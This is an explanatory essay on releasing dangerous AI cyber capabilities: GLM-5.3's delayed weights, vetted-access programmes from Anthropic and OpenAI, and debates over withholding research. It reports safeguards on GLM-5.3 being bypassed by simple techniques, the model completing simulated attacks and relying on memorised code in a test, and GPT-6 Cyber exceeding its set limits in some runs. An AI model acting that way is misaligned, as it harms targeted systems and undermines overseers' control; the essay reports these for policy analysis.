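On 14 August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 and said that it would withhold the weights for about two weeks. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the delay to the fact that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as training went on. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find software flaws. The company had not expected it to improve so much at exploiting them too, though in Z.ai's own tests it was still well behind the best American models at exploiting flaws.

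Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai planned to spend the two weeks on security assessments and stronger safeguards. A small group of launch partners would get access first, and Z.ai would restrict the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

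The delay applied only to the weights of the larger model. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before those weights were released, lists subscriptions to the hosted model from $18 a month. Selling hosted access is compatible with a testing rule, since Z.ai could screen requests and cut off a customer. But the same article reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic later used Flash to turn two known software flaws into a working attack for $20.40. Delaying the larger model's weights therefore did not keep that ability from the public.

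KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the larger model's weights appeared on 28 August, while noze's *GLM-5.3* says 25 August, so the hold lasted between 11 and 14 days. Z.ai released the weights under a licence that requires companies selling access to the model to pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds $10 billion in twelve months. Almost everyone else, including a criminal gang with a rented server, can use and alter the model freely without a review.

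The model card describes the capability tests in useful detail, including the number of tasks, the time limits and the steps Z.ai took to prevent cheating. It contains no results from the safety evaluation that caused the delay, so a reader can't tell what Z.ai and its partners found or what they changed in response.

### Could two weeks have changed the decision?

Testing probably would not have led Z.ai to withhold the weights. The company announced the approximate release date together with the delay, and neither Reuters nor Axios reported any test result that would have made it keep them. A developer can extend a delay if it finds something alarming, but it is more likely to do so if it has committed in advance to a result that would stop the release.

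Two weeks is also a short time for outsiders to test a model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, finished assessing GLM-5.2, the previous version, 22 days after its release. At that pace, an assessment that began when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 would have finished about a week after the public got the weights. Testers with early access or more staff might work faster.

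The time is even shorter for repairs. Z.ai said that its systems, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 of the flaws were public when it announced GLM-5.3, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, and Z.ai was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects. Maintainers have to confirm each flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Some may already have done so, but anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of August could start searching the same code for the remaining flaws.

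The hold could still have been useful if Z.ai had made the model safer in the meantime, but there is some evidence against that too. The security company Irregular later ran the released version through 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Perhaps the tasks resembled authorised security work, which Z.ai wanted to allow. But Anthropic also found that simple techniques could get around the safeguards, though it is a competitor, so its finding deserves some caution. Axios reported that Z.ai itself acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

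Z.ai could have tied the release to an event instead of a date, such as a report from an outside laboratory or the most important projects fixing their worst flaws. That might have taken months, a serious setback for a company that competes on open releases, but the test results could then have affected the outcome.

### Where to put the threshold

It is hard to choose a single threshold because different skills develop at different rates. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the model that prompted the July letter, scored 80.0% on a test of finding software flaws in Z.ai's table, close to the 83.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But when American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20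 such break-ins. A threshold based on finding flaws might have prevented Kimi K3's release, while one based on exploiting them would have allowed it.

Mishcon de Reya suggests that the case for restriction is much stronger once models consistently surpass human experts at attacking computers than before. OpenAI's threshold for biology is far lower, since it concerns the help a model could give a novice. The difference is reasonable if one expects the worst biological attack to do more damage than the worst cyberattack. But whoever sets a threshold has to judge how bad each harm would be and how much of the benefit of openness to give up to avoid it, which tests can't determine.

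Tests can overstate a model's abilities. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately inserted into open-source code. Code that the model remembered from its training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs, the remembered code only confirmed what the model had already found. Still, the model might do worse on a company's private code that it has never seen, and disconnecting it from the internet doesn't remove what it learned in training. A developer who ignores this may withhold a model that is less dangerous than its score suggests.

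Comparing new models with existing ones creates another problem. If a careless company releases a model clearly above the threshold, a more careful competitor can argue that its own equally dangerous model adds no further risk, and the next developer can say the same. The least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone, which is a good reason for Amodei to insist that testing be global. If China or any other leading country stays out, developers elsewhere will have to choose between a threshold that only they respect and a comparison that would justify almost any release.

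### When a model improves after passing

Even a careful test may miss an ability that somebody finds later. After GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to look for unknown flaws in a web browser. Kumari writes that the model found several and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Skilled people working with a model may get results that an automated test doesn't, and the public includes many more skilled people than any developer can hire.

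Other people can also train the model further, and GLM-5.3 shows how much this can achieve. Z.ai started from GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since 16 June, and *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain to the additional training. Less than two months after GLM-5.2's release, the new version scored more than twice as high on tests of exploiting flaws. Another company with Z.ai's skill and money could, in principle, have made similar improvements using the public weights. Someone could have measured GLM-5.2's abilities correctly in June without learning how much further training could improve them.

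This seems to conflict with the results for gpt-oss, which hardly improved at hacking when OpenAI gave it more training. Wallace and colleagues thought this was unsurprising, because the model had already had a great deal of general training. But they used only 264 hacking exercises, while Z.ai used so many simulated work environments that its developers had AI agents build some of them. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for any single cause. It does suggest that a worst-case test is only as reliable as its assumptions about the adversary's effort. A criminal gang probably couldn't repeat what Z.ai did, but a government or a large company might, and it could then publish the improved weights for the gang to download.

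A developer can allow for improvements made after release by leaving a safety margin and withholding models that come near the threshold. The margin would have to be wide to cover improvements as large as Z.ai's, and would then also withhold many models that nobody would ever have made dangerous. Retesting released models every few months would hold back fewer harmless ones, but if an open-weight model fails a later test, its developer can only warn people about it.

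## The case for serving vetted users first

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can give a dangerous ability to some users and withhold it from others. Supporters of differential access want the people who can defend against such an ability to get it first, so that they can repair their systems before attackers have equally good tools.

### A tool without its blueprint

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that because a trained model is a tool as well as information, a developer can let people use it without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it. The paper compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building. Developers who worried about misuse had previously asked mostly what information to publish and what to conceal.

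Publishing part of a model doesn't work nearly as well, because no part of it allows only the good uses. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. The chatbot was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the full version, including the offensive replies. Shevlane similarly criticizes OpenAI's early release of only the smaller versions of GPT-2, which were worse at nearly everything, not just at writing fake news.

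With an interface, the developer can set different rules for different uses. In the early service for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and decided case by case whether to allow social media posts. It could also change the rules later. Customers without the weights can't retrain the model to escape the rules, and a limit on the number of requests makes distillation harder.

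Vetting is most useful when a request doesn't reveal its purpose. Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it, and a tester may type the same words as a criminal. A developer that knows who the tester is and who hired her may be able to tell them apart, but a better filter won't.

Shevlane thinks a better interface could restore some of what researchers lose when they don't have the model's weights. A researcher could propose a modification for the developer to check and carry out, or send the developer a program that examines the model's internal workings and get the results back. Approved researchers might get deeper access if they agreed to keep the design confidential. But these arrangements all depend on the developer's cooperation, which is awkward for a researcher who wants to test the developer's claims.

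### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic shared the model with selected partners, under the name Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Access was by invitation only, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by WaveSpeed, a technology vendor.

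Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet the company's security requirements first.

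Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models this strong within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse, so the partners had limited time. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, while Glasswing had about 200 partners.

In October, Anthropic began taking applications for the Mythos models. It did this by expanding an existing scheme that had loosened the safeguards on its weaker models for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

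- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and the writing of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

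Some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier. Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access and don't have to apply again for current models.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November 2026 version of Mythos is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work so that Anthropic can offer it more broadly. Vetted customers therefore get looser safeguards on a model that other people also use. Fable's safeguards are very important because anyone who defeated them would have much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

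### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity automatically to have fewer requests refused, while a small number of organisations got more permissive models. OpenAI barred even trusted users from stealing data, creating malicious software or running unauthorised tests, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*. In April, it added tiers of access and offered customers in the highest ones a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive approach to a similar risk.

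The scheme became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity programme, which has had two tiers since August. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives defenders the ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outside filters that screen security requests, though the model itself can still refuse. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses much less.

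OpenAI measured how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as helping someone get past a login or combine several flaws into one attack. The ordinary model completed 1.5% of them, the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. One request was for a program that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. A tester might have good reason to want that program, but a thief would want it too.

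GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of writing exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test under standard conditions. Much of Daybreak Red's advantage is that its model refuses fewer requests.

On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a stronger model that it rated Critical, the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework. Selected Daybreak Red customers got it first, and the rest would get it over the next few weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

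| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs it | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who may apply | At first nobody, since Anthropic chose the partners | Organisations, and individuals for Defense Access only | Individuals and organisations doing authorised security work |
| What the company checks | How much damage an attack on the partner could do, and the partner's own security | Identity, type of work and security controls, plus evidence of past work or other credentials for the higher tiers | Identity, account security, intended use and legal declarations |
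| What approval unlocks | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser cyber safeguards | Blue removes the outside filters; Red adds models trained for security work |
| What the company keeps | Data from current Mythos models for 30 days by default | Data for monitoring misuse, with exemptions for some organisations | OpenAI monitors use, and approval doesn't bring an exemption from data retention |
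| How access ends | Members keep existing models on existing terms and move to Specialized Access for newer ones | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation | OpenAI's June guide limits users to their approved work but describes no procedure for removing them |

Anthropic has a similar scheme for biology. In August 2026, its *Expanding support for scientists* said that the Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, which left most biologists with the weaker Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government on a way to give life scientists access to the Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. By November, researchers could apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval in one field doesn't loosen the safeguards in the other. Early access also serves a somewhat different purpose in biology.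 A security team uses its head start to fix vulnerabilities before an attacker finds them, while a biologist usually just wants to continue legitimate research that the safeguards block.

### A hospital's contractor applies

Suppose a four-person firm tests a small hospital's computer network. Its owner can already use Anthropic's public models to review code and plan repairs. She finds a possible flaw in the appointment system and wants to know whether an intruder could exploit it. The model refuses to help, so she decides to apply to the Cyber Verification Program.

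Her firm has to apply, because Anthropic tells organisations that use outside testers to have the testing firm submit the application. Penetration testing falls under Red Team Access, the middle tier. Specialized Access covers tests of critical infrastructure, which might include a hospital, but Anthropic's examples are much larger systems, so Red Team Access is probably right.

A well-known firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or membership of an established industry body. Hers has neither. Anthropic asks a small firm like this for four things:

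1. a business registration at least a year old
2. public information about its testing services
3. at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
4. a work contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed

A contractor who works alone can't meet the third condition. A recent public credit for finding a software flaw, in the firm's own name, would be enough instead. The firm must also declare that it has logins that resist phishing, devices under its own control, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff.

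Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks but says high demand is currently slowing reviews. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for no more than two weeks in total. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits. If it has only one certified tester, it may have to stay in that tier, which lets it check whether a flaw is real but not carry out a full penetration test. If refused, it can apply again after seven days.

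Approval covers only the firm's own systems, so she has to apply again before using the model for the hospital. This second review takes about a week, and she can start it once the firm has any tier. Her staff must operate the model themselves and review everything they deliver, and the hospital can't see the model's raw output. If she starts work for the hospital without this approval, Anthropic can remove her from the programme. Anthropic also keeps her data by default, so she and the hospital will need to think about what happens if a test exposes patient records.

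Even then, her permission has limits. An approval letter from Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (September 2026), limits the applicant to the uses in the application and warns that Anthropic may revoke or narrow the permission. If she later takes on a different kind of work, her approval may not cover it.

### What defenders have found

By Anthropic's own count, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how many had been fixed, but it did say that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. A partner that finds flaws much faster than it can repair them gains less from a head start than one might expect from the total.

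One of OpenAI's results is easier to check. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. An attacker could combine the flaws to break through one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix under the public identifier CVE-2026-15903. In the same announcement, OpenAI claimed to have found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, but it was still working with others to disclose and repair them.

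The figures for GPT-6 Cyber are larger. International Business Times reported that OpenAI had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. OpenAI had also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. It had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs, and there was little independent verification. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a report that the owners had patched everything. Both accounts could be true if the 304 were only the most serious cases. Even then, a patch protects a hospital only once it is installed there. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw.

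Most of OpenAI's results come from its own researchers, so they are better evidence that strong models can help defenders than that access schemes help them. A company could search open-source software and report the flaws without giving any customer the model. There is less evidence from customers. In OpenAI's announcement, the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. That is encouraging, but companies choose which customers to quote.

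### Small and foreign defenders

Glasswing's first partners included some of the richest technology companies. A small hospital probably has fewer security staff and needs more help, but it had no way to apply. Anthropic's choice of partners is still defensible because millions of people use the same software. When Google repairs Chrome or volunteers repair Linux, the hospital benefits without joining Glasswing. But Google won't find mistakes in how the hospital set up its own network.

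The companies have tried to reach smaller defenders by giving them a model's results without the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. A security product could run Mythos in the background and show the customer only a suggested repair. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a business customer's own code and suggests fixes, and a person must approve each one. OpenAI also supplies its models through security companies, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* counted 16 such partners in August.

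This seems a good way to reach a hospital that already pays for security software. It also carries less risk than giving every hospital an account, though attackers can still learn from a repair where the flaw was. Cost is another obstacle, and the companies have offered to cover some of it. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

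The Vanguard USA reports that some vetted security researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own figures support them, since Blue completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests. OpenAI can reply that those requests are the most useful to criminals and that defenders who need them answered can apply for Red. That is reasonable if approval is quick, but much less so if competent testers have to wait for access while attackers use models they can already download.

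Foreign institutions have a harder problem, because better evidence about their work may not get them in. Under the October version of its rules, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the technology and the risk that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are sensible, but a hospital can't change its country's laws. Institutions can also lose access after approval, as happened in June 2026 when a US government order suspended the use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Glasswing's expansion to more than 15 countries helps, and Anthropic says it wants to go much further.

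### Stolen and misused accounts

A vetted account is an obvious target for thieves because it offers abilities the public doesn't have. An honest company may also have a dishonest employee. Vetting establishes who the customer is and what work it does, but it can't show what every user will do later.

Both companies have therefore added protections that continue after approval. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key since September 2026. For GPT-6 Cyber, it accepts requests from customers' software by default only if they come from approved networks. It has also added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is allowed to do. Anthropic limits the number of users in its two higher tiers and will require stronger login protection for Defense Access from 15 December.

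These measures should stop a thief who has only a password. They are less effective against an authorised employee on an approved network, whose requests look much like everyone else's. Monitoring may catch him eventually, but he keeps any exploit the model has already written. Anthropic also relies on applicants to declare some of their own security controls. It lets some exempt organisations use the programme without data retention, which leaves less to examine after an incident.

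The model can cause trouble even when its user is honest. A security model acts on its own for long periods and may attack a system its user never meant to include. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. In graded runs without extra safety instructions, it went outside them 0.07% of the time, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to International Business Times. This is a large improvement if it holds outside OpenAI's tests. At that rate, though, thousands of customers running the model daily would still see some failures.

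### The seller as gatekeeper

Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules, judge the applications and sell the product. A company in that position could favour large customers or be slow to approve a rival, and some of the criteria are loose enough to allow this. In its June guide, OpenAI said it would consider an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a famous company can demonstrate much more easily than a hospital's contractor. The guide also says a purchase doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation, and a rejected applicant's main remedy is to apply to Anthropic again.

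Shevlane anticipated the objection and replied that the developer doesn't have to make these decisions alone. Governments or independent bodies could set standards for who gets which capabilities. He also suggested a shared organisation that would host models from many developers and apply consistent rules to all of them.

He also doubts that open release would spread power as widely as its supporters hope. Anyone who downloads a model can decide how to use it, but gets no say in how other people use theirs. Some tools mostly help people who are already powerful. For example, selling handcuffs to everyone wouldn't give everyone the power to make arrests, and free AI surveillance software doesn't enable an employee to put his boss under surveillance.

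Shevlane's defence is a good answer to the claim that openness is automatically democratic, but it doesn't justify letting a seller choose its own rules, because it depends on someone outside the company having a real say. The US government has that say in Specialized Access, which may reassure an American power company more than a foreign hospital.

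## The case for leaving some research unpublished

The simplest argument for leaving some papers, methods and datasets unpublished is that once a method is public, anyone with the skill and computing power can use it. Anthropic can cut off a Glasswing partner that misuses Mythos, but it couldn't stop someone who had learned how to build Mythos from a paper. People who make this argument usually add that a published method helps every competitor, including careless ones, and that publishing speeds up progress, which leaves less time for research on making AI safe.

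Concerns about publishing AI research fall into two groups. Some research describes something dangerous in itself, such as a list of toxins that would get past a safety check. Other research is harmless on its own but brings very powerful AI closer. A journal can restrict access to a list of toxins fairly easily, but it is much harder to know what to do about an idea that makes all AI systems a little better.

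### Openness and the race

Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "information hazard", examined the second concern in 2017. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* defines "openness" as releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable. He found almost nothing against it in the short term, since more people can use existing techniques at little cost. The effects over a somewhat longer period are less clear, because companies may spend less on research if they can't profit from their own ideas, but the best researchers prefer employers who let them publish. His best guess was that a laboratory that chose to be more open would speed up progress, and that this would probably be good.

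He was more worried about the period just before somebody builds AI that is far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest, so the race is closer. Suppose the leader has a working system and needs another six months to build and test the controls that keep it safe. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, it would lose its place to any rival that skipped the work. The more rivals there are, the more likely one is to skip it. The same problem arises if the controls make the system slower or less capable.

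Bostrom gave much less weight to the argument that openness leaves less time for safety work. He accepted that it might, partly because safety research would be fairly open anyway and so would gain less from a general increase in openness. But he expected a little more openness to speed up progress only modestly. He also pointed out that faster progress has value for people alive today, almost 1% of whom die each year. Someone who puts them ahead of future generations has a reason to want advanced AI sooner.

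Some of the long-term effects favour openness. A close race makes it harder for a small group to keep all the benefits of AI for itself. Outsiders can also help with safety. Bostrom thought their help might matter more there than elsewhere, because a team can more easily fool itself about whether its system is safe than about whether it works. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things.

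A laboratory could try to get the benefits of both policies by publishing freely now and stopping when the race becomes dangerous. Bostrom thought early openness would do little harm, since ideas released years in advance would have spread by then anyway. But if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, others have little reason to believe it will later share the benefits of advanced AI.

His argument for secrecy depends heavily on who is in the lead. A developer with a lead can slow down, but it doesn't have to. A reckless leader could use the same secrecy to get further ahead, leaving cautious rivals with less chance of catching up. The argument would be much stronger for a laboratory that had committed in advance to using its lead for safety.

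### An institute that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, applied this kind of reasoning to its own work. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

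MIRI was working on basic theory, and its director, Nate Soares, didn't think anyone could predict what the theory would lead to. He illustrated this with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for every result, so that a user knows how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. If MIRI's ideas turned out to resemble interval arithmetic, it should publish them as widely as possible. If they resembled probability theory, publishing them might help others build powerful AI before anyone could control it. It could take years to find out which, so MIRI preferred to wait.

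Soares also expected the new policy to help the researchers themselves. They tended to avoid thinking about ideas that they worried might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Under the policy, they could develop an idea first and decide later whether to publish it. They would also spend less time explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders, who in Soares's experience had gained little from them.

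He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get useful criticism and persuade donors that its work deserved support. If MIRI released a result late, others would have less time to build on it and might already have duplicated it. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research considerably.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he didn't blame secrecy. Blaming secrecy would be unfair on this evidence, because most ambitious research fails and there was no open version of the project for comparison. But secrecy did prevent outsiders who could have found a flaw in the theory from looking for one.

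When MIRI's nondisclosure policy began, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it would at least generate data about the consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). The policy has produced very little data, because most of MIRI's work was still undisclosed at the end of 2020. In 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its main focus.

### From secrecy to prohibition

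An institute can withhold only its own discoveries. In November 2025, members of MIRI's policy team proposed stopping certain research everywhere. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition against building AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues believe such a system, built with anything like current knowledge, could plausibly cause human extinction.

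Most of the treaty concerns computing power. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would not be controlled. Scher and colleagues argue that these limits would eventually stop working if research continued, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years.

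Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. Governments could respond by lowering the limits every year, but they would eventually have to inspect home computers.

The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with training methods that avoid monitoring and improvements to AI chips. An international body would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which were forbidden. Nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this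 monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" and that no government is currently willing to sign such a treaty. The line between general and specific research would also be hard to draw, since a better way to train a medical model may work equally well for other models.

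The proposal addresses a problem with voluntary secrecy. A laboratory that keeps a method to itself goes on using it, so its rivals slow down while its own models keep improving. This could give a cautious leader the time that Bostrom wanted it to have, but it doesn't give the rest of the world any more time before powerful AI arrives. A ban might give the world more time, but it would put thousands of scientists under state supervision. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would justify that. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely will find little to like in the treaty, because it would mostly burden research that has done no harm.

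### What the laboratories keep back

The companies that build the most powerful models have been publishing less for years. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", as Axios reported. The GPT-4 technical report, released in March 2023, omitted the model's size, design, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition as well as safety.

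Google researchers invented the transformer and published it in 2017, but Google DeepMind has also become more careful about what it publishes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Outsiders have had trouble finding out even how many people worked on some models. Scher and colleagues tried to count the field's researchers from published contributor lists. They found 470 names for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, but Anthropic and xAI had not published enough for a count.

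These companies still publish a lot, but in 2026 they have often released a result while withholding the means of producing it. For example, a competitor who wanted to build a similar model learned little from OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts except that such a model was possible.

### Ways of holding something back

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profit groups, has collected methods for researchers who are worried about a paper. Most begin with pre-publication review, a check for possible harms before the work becomes public. The review can be a checklist that the researcher fills in or a long process with several rounds of approval. A slow process may annoy researchers into avoiding it, so the Partnership suggests clearing low-risk work quickly and spending the time on the rest. Small groups may lack the resources for an elaborate review.

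A reviewer who finds a problem can recommend delaying publication until a protection is ready, until a date announced in advance, or until some event, such as another group preparing to publish the same thing. An announced date reassures people that the work will appear, but that date may come before the protection is ready.

Researchers can also publish the main finding without the details needed to repeat it. This works only if they can tell which details matter. The Partnership imagines a careful organisation that publishes only the parts it considers harmless, and a student who then works out the rest and posts everything. Something close to this had already happened with GPT-2.

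The author can also deposit the sensitive details with a body that screens requests for them. Other scientists can then check the work, though someone has to decide who is a scientist with a good reason to see the details. A researcher who holds work back in any of these ways risks losing credit for it, because there is generally no way to register a discovery without publishing it.

It is often unclear whom to warn. EFF pointed out in discussing GPT-2 that some problems have no company that could fix them. Someone who finds a way to make perfectly convincing fake videos could tell people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that work.

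In 2021 the Partnership published a white paper with six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Individual researchers should disclose more about their work in their papers, and should make it normal to discuss its possible consequences.
- Heads of research should review those consequences earlier in a project, and should commend researchers who identify bad ones.
- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review, and should set up a separate process for judging papers by their risk.

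All six are meant to make people notice a danger while they can still do something about it. This is sensible, because a reviewer who first sees a project when it is finished has few options left. None of them is an instruction to withhold a paper. A published discussion of possible harms might give someone the idea of causing them, so the Partnership considered letting authors submit the discussion to reviewers without publishing it.

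Researchers seemed fairly open to review in late 2019, when Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 59% agreed that laboratories should check work for possible harms before publishing it. The field has changed and grown so much since then that the figure is mainly of historical interest. Respondents were also agreeing to review in general, which is easier than accepting a decision to hold back one's own paper.

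### The toxins that got through

The best recent example of these tools comes from biology. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies. DNA contains the instructions for making proteins, and a few proteins are deadly poisons, so many of these companies use software to check each order against a list of known dangerous sequences. AI design tools can now propose proteins that differ in sequence from a known poison but might have the same effect. The screening software may miss them because it looks for similar sequences, much as a plagiarism checker may miss a good paraphrase.

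Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tested this in 2023 while preparing for a workshop at the University of Washington. According to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, he worked with Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker to generate alternative versions of ricin, a poison found in castor beans. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the potentially harmful ones passed the screening. At the workshop that October, Greg McKelvey, who was responsible for biosecurity at the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute their paper.

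The team spent the next two years treating the discovery like a software flaw, telling the people who could fix it and working with them on a repair. A larger test confirmed the weakness when thousands of variants got through the screening software. The software's makers then updated it, and in a second trial it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication.

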